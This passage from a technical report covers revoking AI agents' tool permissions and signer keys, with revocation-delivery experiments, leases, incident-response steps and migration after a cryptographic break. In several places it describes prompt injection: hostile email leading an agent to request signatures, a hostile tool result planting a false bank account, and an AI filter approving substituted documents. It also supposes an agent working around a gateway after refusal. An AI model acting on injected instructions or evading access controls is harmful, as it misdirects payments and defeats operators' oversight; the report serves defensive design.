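Each run made the same 225 calls, of which 112 would create a file and 113 would create a database row. The researchers spread the calls evenly over the gateways, so A's gateways got 113 and B's got 112. To cause the fault, they added a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its messages to its gateways. Keycloak could still reach B, and the agent's calls could still reach every gateway.

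The researchers compared normal delivery, the fault and recovery in 30 rounds, then repeated all 30 on a second set of machines. They counted files and database rows instead of relying on the gateways' reports. Under normal delivery, the gateways refused every call. In every faulted run, receiver B acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 of their calls, and every one took effect. Once the researchers removed the firewall rule, B's gateways received the revocation and refused every call.

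The 112 calls are 49.78% of the total, a share the researchers fixed in advance when they assigned calls to gateways. If receiver B had served only two gateways, the share would have been about 25%. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often revocations fail in practice or how much damage a typical failure does. The 60 identical results don't make it a more precise estimate, because the same layout produced all of them.

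In the experiment, the gateway never received the revocation, yet the operator would have seen nothing wrong. Keycloak correctly recorded the message as delivered, so nothing triggered a resend. In a separate test, a receiver successfully collected revocations by polling Keycloak, but polling wouldn't have repaired this fault because Keycloak no longer listed the acknowledged message as pending. The repair therefore has to be triggered by a missing receipt from the gateway.

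A smaller test on one machine used different policy software and caused the fault differently. Again, 112 of 225 calls took effect, this time because the fault cut off the software that controlled the 112 file calls.

### An agent that chooses its own calls

The main experiment replayed a fixed list of calls, but a real agent reacts to a refusal, so Liu, Yu and Zhang also tested an agent from MCPMark, a public set of tasks for agents that use MCP tools. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older, small OpenAI model, and attempted ten file and database tasks twice under each condition. The researchers revoked its permission after its first tool call finished but before it saw the result.

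Under normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 of its 20 runs, and the gateway refused them all. In the other three runs it stopped without trying again. Under the fault, it made 344 more calls across 18 runs, and all of them went through. They caused 145 changes to files or databases, though many of the calls changed nothing.

The ratio of 344 to 31 isn't a meaningful measure of the harm, because an agent soon gives up when it meets refusals but otherwise keeps working. The agent was also poor at its tasks. It completed only 4 of 60 runs, and those 60 included 20 in which it kept its permission. A more capable model might make more successful changes under the fault, and might also look for a way around the gateway after a refusal, which this test didn't measure.

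### Why a stored message can't prove completion

No amount of evidence from C0 to C3 can establish that a revocation is complete. Liu, Yu and Zhang prove this by comparing two cases whose records are identical up to C3. In the first, every gateway gets the revocation and refuses the agent's calls. In the second, one receiver loses contact with a gateway, and that gateway lets a call through.

A monitor that has only those records must give the same verdict in both cases, so it either wrongly reports "complete" in the second or misses completion in the first. It needs either evidence from the gateways and the tools, or a guarantee about what a gateway does when it receives nothing.

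Gateway receipts close much of this gap, but a receipt shows only that the gateway has recorded the revocation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted. Suppose that at 9:55 an agent schedules a payment for 10:30, and the company revokes its permission at 10:00. Even if every gateway sends a receipt by 10:01, the bank may still make the payment at 10:30.

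Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a cancellation reply, a revoked token and a stopped process don't together prove that an agent's work has ended, since a queue elsewhere may already have accepted a job. Their remedy is a fence, which is a check made at the service that would carry out the job, at the moment it acts. The scheduled job still went ahead in three test runs without a fence, and the service rejected it in two runs with one. If a service offers no way to check or block pending work, their method reports the outcome as indeterminate, however much time has passed.

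Liu, Yu and Zhang built a monitor that requires evidence for all six stages. They compared it with simpler rules in eight test cases, and the revocation was complete in only one of them. A rule that accepted C3 as completion was wrong in seven cases, and a rule that accepted C4 was wrong in five. The full monitor made no mistakes, but its designers also wrote the cases, so this mostly confirms that it follows its own rules. Under one of those rules, a late receipt can't erase a violation, so an operator can't report success just because the last gateway eventually caught up.

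A "complete" result from the monitor covers only the gateways, calls and period that the operator listed beforehand. A ninth gateway that the operator forgot to list could keep accepting the agent's calls, and the monitor would miss a payment scheduled for after the period. The monitor also accepts the records for C0 to C2 without checking them. For a tool run by another company, evidence for C5 has to come from that company's logs, which the operator may not be able to see.

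### Two results that missed their targets

Liu, Yu and Zhang compared ten ways to spread revocations in a simulation of 1,000 gateways. The most promising method sent each revocation directly to the gateways and let any that missed it recover it from other gateways or a shared log. When direct messages to 20% of gateways were blocked, gateways using this method accepted an average of 0.9 calls each after the revocation, compared with 50.5 for gateways that only checked a log every ten seconds.

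With 50% blocked, the repair method's figure rose to 1.7 unauthorised calls per gateway, still far below 50.5. But the method needed 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance, so they counted it as a failure. Publishing that result was good practice. A company needn't adopt the same limit, though, and many would accept a few extra messages to prevent about 49 unauthorised calls per gateway.

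The second disappointment was a method that used risk estimates to decide where to concentrate revocation effort. It had looked promising in a model, and the researchers required it to reduce harm by at least 30% on records of real agent tasks. It did slightly worse than treating everything alike, though the difference could be due to chance.

### From an agent's permission to a signer's key

The proof also applies to a stolen signer's key, because it depends only on a gap between the last acknowledgement and the software that makes the decision. A server that distributes a new list of trusted signers can record a successful download while the host is still using the old list. In Metere's design, hosts keep using the old list until they restart.

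The measurements are harder to generalize. Liu, Yu and Zhang knew all eight gateways, but a signer that serves many companies may not know which hosts trust it, and it can't collect receipts from hosts it doesn't know about. A single company with its own hosts and an up-to-date inventory is much closer to the experiment.

When the stolen key belongs to a signer, C4 also requires the host to remove the key from its trust root and discard any stored decisions based on that key. If the host only removes the key, it may refuse new approvals from the thief but keep calling a hostile server it admitted earlier. Each host's receipt should therefore cover both steps.

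C5 is harder to define. Withdrawing an agent's permission forbids every later call by that agent, but after the company withdraws a signer's key, calls to an honest server become acceptable again as soon as another signer approves the server. Whoever stole the key may also have used it to approve servers under names nobody knows. The company therefore can't list the forbidden calls in advance and has to search for every call that relied on the old key.

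The company can also use the key to approve a harmless test server before retiring it, then have every host try to connect to that server afterwards. A host that accepts the server still trusts the key. This test catches hosts that report an update they haven't applied, but only among hosts the company knows about.

### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

The other way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to use a lease, which guarantees that a gateway stops when it receives nothing. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the method for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. In the paper's example, a workstation gets a lease on a program file and can use its copy freely for ten seconds. Before changing the file, the server requests approval from each leaseholder. If one doesn't respond, the server waits for that lease to expire, so a broken connection delays the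 change by ten seconds at most.

A gateway could hold an agent's permission as a lease, which expires unless the issuer renews it. The freshness statements suggested earlier for tool servers are also leases. If permissions last 60 seconds and the issuer stops renewing one at 10:00:00, every gateway should refuse the agent by 10:01:00, plus an allowance for clock error. With such leases, receiver B's gateways in the main experiment would have stopped accepting the agent's calls within about a minute, despite the firewall rule.

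Leases also help with gateways and hosts that nobody has listed. For files that many computers share, Gray and Cheriton have the server broadcast regular lease renewals that leave out any file about to change, so the server doesn't need to know who holds a copy. A signer could likewise broadcast a list of current approvals and omit the ones it has withdrawn. Every host that follows the lease rule would stop using the withdrawn approvals, including hosts the signer doesn't know about.

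Agents can do a lot in a minute, however. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that makes 100 calls a second and counted the calls it could make after revocation:

| Method | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| Permission lasts 60 seconds | 6,000 |
| Gateway checks the permission when the agent uses it, with some delay | 2,400 |
| Revocation message arrives after five seconds | 500 |
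| Permission lasts for 50 calls | 50 |

The lease figure is the agent's speed multiplied by the lease's length, so a faster agent does more damage under the same lease. A limit on the number of calls avoids this problem but works badly for slow agents, because an agent that makes one call an hour would take more than two days to use up 50 calls. A permission should therefore have both limits and end when either is reached.

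### What leases cost when renewals fail

When a renewal doesn't arrive, a gateway can't tell whether the permission was withdrawn or the renewal was lost, so it cuts off some honest agents too. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) measures this trade-off for agents that start other agents. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds, and a service accepts a child agent only with a recent heartbeat. After the parent stops signing heartbeats, its children lose access within 40 seconds, as long as clocks agree. Honest children also lose access if heartbeats fail to arrive for 40 seconds.

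In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts when they accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when the limit was 10 seconds. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the rate for the 30-second limit to 0.01%, so a company can recover some of the lost availability without accepting older heartbeats.

A longer failure can stop everything and slow recovery. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes such a case from October 2025. Amazon's cloud used leases to track its physical servers, and renewing the leases depended on DynamoDB, a database service. When DynamoDB failed at 11:48 pm, the leases began to expire. Virtual machines already running carried on, but customers couldn't start new ones.

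The database recovered at 2:25 am, but so many servers needed new leases at once that attempts timed out before they finished. Each failed attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and didn't restore all the leases until 5:28 am. These leases were unrelated to agent permissions, but a company whose gateways all renew through one service could face the same backlog. Such a company should test a restart with every lease expired and limit how many renewals the service accepts at a time.

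Leases don't help if the thief has the key that signs the renewals. Deochake acknowledges that someone with the parent's key can keep producing heartbeats, and that services then need an instruction to reject the key. A signer's key therefore needs its own lease, renewed by a different key. The one-hour timestamp in the TUF catalogue described earlier works this way, because a thief with only the targets keys can't renew it.

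A company can combine leases with revocation messages. The messages stop reachable gateways within seconds, so the lease matters only for unreachable ones and can be longer, perhaps ten minutes, so that gateways keep working through short outages. At Parakhin's 100 calls a second, though, an unreachable gateway could accept 60,000 calls in that time. A limit of 1,000 calls per renewal would prevent this, but an agent working at that speed would then stop ten seconds after its last renewal, even during a harmless outage.

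## Responding to a stolen server key, a stolen signer key and a broken algorithm

A hypothetical company shows how the delays after a theft add up. Its 1,000 hosts together make 6,000 calls an hour to one tool server that looks up and pays invoices. A thief copies the server's private key. The operator takes 24 hours to notice, and the company takes another four to decide to block the key. These figures are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

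### A stolen server key

The table shows how long the last host could keep accepting the stolen key under three arrangements. Each total includes the 28 hours for detection and decision.

| What makes a host stop | Longest wait after the decision | Total exposure | Calls exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host reloads its trust settings once a week | 168 hours | 196 hours | 1,176,000 |
| The server's approval expires after a day | 24 hours | 52 hours | 312,000 |
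| The server's freshness statement expires after an hour | 1 hour | 29 hours | 174,000 |

These worst-case totals assume that every host waits as long as possible and that the thief can divert every call. If the hosts' weekly reloads are spread evenly, the average host waits 84 hours and the first total falls to 672,000 calls.

With hourly freshness statements, faster revocation would help little, because detection now takes up 24 of the 29 hours. Cutting the statement's lifetime to five minutes would reduce the number of affected calls by 5,500, while detecting the theft 12 hours sooner would reduce it by 72,000.

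The company could notice sooner by comparing its hosts' logs with the server's. If the thief diverts the calls from 50 hosts, about 300 calls an hour appear in the hosts' logs but not in the server's. Catching this within two hours would cut the exposure to seven hours, or 42,000 calls. A careful thief would pass each call on to the real server so that the counts matched, but those calls would arrive from an unfamiliar address.

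The figure for day-long approvals assumes the operator keeps renewing the approval for the same key. If the operator switched to a new key every day, a thief who had lost access to the server could use a copied key for at most 24 hours.

### What an outage of the freshness service costs

Suppose the service that issues the statements goes down for four hours and hosts fail closed. If the server fetches a new statement every 30 minutes, its current one has between 30 and 60 minutes left when the outage starts. Once that statement expires, hosts refuse the server's calls for up to three and a half hours, blocking up to 21,000 calls. If the service covers 20 equally busy servers, the outage blocks up to 420,000 calls.

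Hourly statements protect 138,000 more calls per theft than day-long approvals do. With one such outage and one theft a year, the company loses about three honest calls for each one it protects. With one theft every ten years, it loses about 30. That may be worthwhile for payments but is not for weather reports. With a second copy of the service on separate systems, the company would lose fewer honest calls without giving a thief more time to use a stolen key.

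### A stolen signer key

Suppose the thief has a signer's key and approves a hostile server, which the hosts call 6,000 times an hour. Short-lived approvals and freshness statements don't help if the same key signs them, because the thief can issue new ones. Hosts stop calling the server only when they remove the signer. If they do that at a weekly reload, the exposure is 196 hours under all three arrangements.

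Hosts therefore need a short-lived list of trusted signers, signed by a threshold of separate offline keys, as in TUF. If the keyholders need two hours to sign a new list, and an online service with its own key confirms every hour which list is current, the exposure is 24 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 hours, or 186,000 calls. The thief can't extend it with the stolen signer key, because that key signs neither the list nor the confirmation.

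Detection in 24 hours is optimistic here, because a forged approval leaves no entry in the signer's records. If detection takes 30 days, the total rises to 727 hours and more than 4.3 million calls. The company can detect forgeries much sooner by having its hosts report every approval they accept and comparing those reports with the signer's records each hour. Any approval missing from the records is either a forgery or a clerical error.

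Removing the signer also cuts off the honest servers it approved. If there are 20 of them, each as busy as the invoice server, and staff check and re-sign them one at a time, taking ten minutes each, the last comes back after 3 hours and 20 minutes. Hosts lose 210,000 calls, more than the thief's server received. They lose no calls to servers that a second signer has also approved.

An attacker may not need to copy the key if an agent can request signatures. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) studies agents that sign code and documents with keys kept in hardware. The hardware prevents copying, but it can't distinguish the operator's request from one that a hostile email has led the agent to make. Across 144 trials, such attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time without extra checks and never succeeded with all the checks in place.

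The most reliable check compares the document's hash with one the operator registered before the agent started reading. When the operator can't know the document in advance, a person has to approve the signature. An AI filter on its own approved a substitute document in all 60 trials where the file had a plausible name. A signer that uses agents to prepare approvals should therefore have a person check each one, especially when staff are re-signing 20 approvals in a hurry.

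### The emergency sequence

Once the company has decided to act, it should take these steps in order:

1. Block the key on every host. The block names the public key, so it covers every approval for that key, whoever signed it.
2. Stop running sessions. Hosts close their connections to the server, delete cached permissions and cancel jobs that haven't run yet. They save a copy of each affected session for investigators and then end it. The company also revokes any access tokens the hosts sent to the server.
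3. Replace the key. The operator finds out how the old key leaked and creates a new one on a clean machine, because otherwise the thief may copy the new key too.
4. Re-sign the approvals. The signer confirms each request through a channel that doesn't depend on the stolen key. If the stolen key was the signer's own, staff work from an independent record, since the thief may have altered the signer's.
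5. Review past calls, starting from the earliest time the theft could have happened.
6. Confirm enforcement by having every host try to connect to a harmless test server that uses the blocked key or an approval from it.

Replacing the key first gets the agents working again, but a host will still accept anything the thief signs with the old key until that key is blocked there.

Even with hourly statements, the review covers 174,000 calls, which is too many to check by hand. If 1% of them made payments, staff can compare those 1,740 with the bank's records, and a program can search the rest for changed data or suspicious instructions.

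The company should also run the test in step 6 immediately after the block. If five laptops haven't applied the block, they will keep making about 30 calls an hour to the affected server while everyone else uses the new key.

### How agents differ from browsers

The host needs a rule for handling security warnings because an agent working at 3 am has nobody to ask, unlike a person who sees a warning in a browser. The agent's actions may also be hard to reverse. For example, a company may never recover a payment to a thief's account.

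Tool definitions and results also stay in the model's context, the text it reads before each step, after the connection closes. Suppose the hostile invoice server reports that a supplier has changed bank accounts. The host blocks the server at 14:00, but the message is still in the context, so at 15:00 the agent may pay the wrong account through a bank's legitimate server. The emergency sequence therefore ends whole sessions. The company also has to search any notes or summaries the agent saved for later sessions, since they may repeat the false account number.

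An agent may work all day through a connection it opened in the morning. A host that checks approvals only when it connects would keep using a blocked server until evening, so hosts should check before every call.

Central administration makes recovery easier, because a company can usually send a block to all its hosts, count the replies and force a restart. Developers who run agents on their own laptops often have no such support, and their position is closer to that of browser users.

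### Failing closed by the harm a call can do

When a host can't learn a server's status, the reasonable choice depends on what the call could do. The host should refuse the call if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the server is compromised, given that its status is missing, *H* is the harm a hostile call could do, and *C* is the cost of refusing. Suppose *p* is one in 10,000 and a refusal costs $1. A call that could misdirect a $50,000 payment has an expected harm of $5, so the host refuses it. A weather lookup that could do $10 of harm has an expected harm of a tenth of a cent, so the host allows it. Nobody knows *p* precisely, but the harms differ so widely that a rough estimate is often enough.

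A company could turn this into a few simple settings, such as these:

| What the call can do | Oldest status the host accepts | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Read public information | 1 day | The host logs a warning and allows calls for a week |
| Read private data | 1 hour | The host refuses |
| Send, change or delete something | 1 hour | The host refuses unless a person approves |
| Move money or change access rights | 10 minutes | The host refuses unless two people approve |

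The main difficulty with this approach is that a compromised tool can cause harm through other tools. A compromised weather server can return instructions that lead the model to call an uncompromised payment server, so the $10 estimate is far too low if the same session can pay invoices. A host should rate each session by the most harmful tool in it, or run lookups and payments in separate sessions. Under this rule, a general assistant with access to both email and a bank account would fail closed for nearly everything, which is a real drawback and a good reason to give each agent fewer tools.

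Failing closed also lets attackers halt work without stealing a key, by taking the freshness service offline. For most payments, a day's delay is better than paying a thief. The company can also check how many hosts have lost the service. If only one host in 1,000 has lost it, somebody may be blocking that host's connection, whereas an outage is more likely if all of them lose it at once. In an outage, the company could relax the rule for low-risk calls, but not for payments, since an attacker might have caused the outage.

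Making the rule stricter for calls that could do more harm also makes operators less likely to turn off the checks after a bad outage, because routine lookups continue to work.

Asking a person to approve a call works only if someone is available. In Sambrook and Sovio's design, a request that nobody answers in time counts as refused, which is the right default overnight. The approval should also apply only to that exact call. Sambrook and Sovio cite a flaw in a code editor that let an attacker swap in a malicious command after the user had approved the original configuration once.

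### When every key fails at once

If someone finds a practical way to compute private keys from public ones, every key of that type fails at the same time. As with the weak eMudhra keys, there may be no break-in to detect. Rotating to a new key of the same type doesn't help, because the new key is just as weak. A three-of-five threshold doesn't help either, because the attacker can compute all five keys.

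On 2 December 2026, three US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid, and said it was separate from the lattice research Anthropic had just published (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). By 5 December, none of these agencies had named the affected algorithms.

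The NSA's guidance tells operators to look for several kinds of key, including elliptic-curve keys smaller than P-384 and EdDSA keys, the family that includes Ed25519. Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography libraries, infers in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought.

Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's CA, was less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he points out that the NSA's earlier guidance already favoured P-384 and large RSA keys, so the same list might have appeared without any new attack. Garrett, in *What do we do with keys?* (2026), adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so leaving out Ed25519 doesn't show that it is insecure. But the NSA doesn't recommend 2,048-bit RSA keys either, and the list doesn't flag them, which made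 Garrett suspect that elliptic curves have a particular problem.

Browser makers then gave stronger evidence about P-256. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting P-256 CA keys on 15 March 2027. Mozilla is also moving away from P-256, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). The evidence about Ed25519 is weaker because Ed25519 uses a different curve, and the attack might not work on it. Still, the risk is high enough that new schemes should not depend on Ed25519 alone.

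NIST (2026), the US standards agency, responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to these standards. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms but didn't say whether any are affected now.

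NIST had finished its previous transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), only in October. That plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030 (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Britain is keeping to its existing timetable, which has organisations finish the most important work by the start of 2031. A company launching an agent scheme needn't wait for either deadline, because changing the algorithm is easiest before other companies depend on it.

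### What an Ed25519-only scheme must change

The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. Valsorda recommends it wherever software supports it, with 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. But Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, cautions that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. ML-DSA also relies on structured lattices, and Anthropic said its November results "lower our long-term confidence" in those, although the results don't threaten systems in use today.

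The few keys that sign the list of signers should therefore use two unrelated algorithms, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that relies on hash functions. Hosts must require both signatures, because if either one were enough, an attacker would need to break only the weaker algorithm. An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, one common version of ML-DSA takes 3,309, and the smallest version of SLH-DSA takes 7,856. The pair comes to about 11 kB, which is a lot for a website to send with every connection but trivial for a list that hosts fetch once an hour.

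A scheme built only on Ed25519 has to change in several places:

- The trust root must state the algorithm for each key, and hosts must reject any signature that uses another. If the signed file could choose, an attacker would choose the weak one.
- The approval format needs room for two signatures. Metere's has room for only one, so every host needs an update before any server can switch.
- Hosts must be able to get a new trust root without relying on Ed25519. A company can use its device-management system, provided that system's own signatures are sound.
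- Logs and timestamp services need new keys too. Otherwise an attacker can backdate a forged approval to before the algorithm failed.
- Signing hardware may need replacing. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA.

Signers' keys should be replaced first because a broken one can vouch for any server, as Garrett notes of CA intermediates and websites. If each attack is expensive, attackers will spend their money on signers. Chrome is following the same order and will reject P-256 keys in CAs but continue to accept them in websites' own certificates.

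Hurst warns that clients that trust a new root stay exposed for as long as they also trust the old one. The company therefore has to add the new keys, re-sign every approval and then remove the old keys from every host. A forgotten server that still has only an Ed25519 approval will stop working at the last step, so the company needs an inventory of algorithms before it starts.

The web's certificate authorities (CAs) show how much preparation matters. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) counted 340 CA certificates with P-256 keys, belonging to eight of the 43 CA owners in Chrome's programme. About 23% of unexpired website certificates depend on them. Amazon's and Google's CAs both got 102 days' notice. Amazon's has 27 intermediates with P-256 keys but also 35 with larger curves, so it can move its customers to those. Google's has nine with P-256 keys and none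 with larger elliptic curves.

NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) uses "crypto agility" to mean the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting operations. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats it as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. An agent scheme can test its agility now by having a signer that uses a second algorithm approve a few real servers. Builds can fail when old clients first receive a new key format in a live update, as happened with Sigstore in 2024.

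### Who may order a removal

Inside one company, one on-call security engineer should be able to block any key for 24 hours. Making the block permanent or lifting it early should require two people, including one responsible for the agents' work. The rules differ because a mistaken approval can give a thief access, which is worse than losing a few hours of work to a mistaken block.

The engineer needs a key that can sign blocks but never approvals. In the earlier example, this would avoid the two-hour wait for the offline keyholders to sign a new list, cutting the exposure from 31 hours to 29. Someone who stole the blocking key could still halt every agent. Hosts could limit this by requiring a second person's signature before they block the last remaining signer.

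An outsider who can prove that a key is compromised should also be able to get it blocked. A signer could publish an address for messages signed with a compromised key, like those from the eMudhra researcher, and automatically block the key when one arrives. This would work at weekends, and the signer could not delay the block for fear of losing customers.

When several companies share a signer, the makers of host software will probably have to decide, even though some may also run signers. Google had a similar conflict of interest with P-256. By Hurst's count, Google's CA issued about two thirds of the affected certificates, yet Chrome still set the deadline. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't yet judge whether the deadline is too strict or too lenient, because nobody has published the attack.

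Chrome's rule also doesn't apply to private CAs that an organisation has added to the browser. Most agent schemes would be private too, so no browser maker will remove their weak keys.

A company can't count on an official announcement that an algorithm has failed. Soghoian complains that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, has said very little, while the most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. A company should therefore decide in advance, in writing, what will trigger a replacement, such as a major browser dropping the algorithm for CA keys. Under that rule, the company would have started replacing P-256 on 3 December. The rule wouldn't have covered Ed25519, which public website CAs don't use, so the company also needs a named person who can order a replacement on incomplete evidence.
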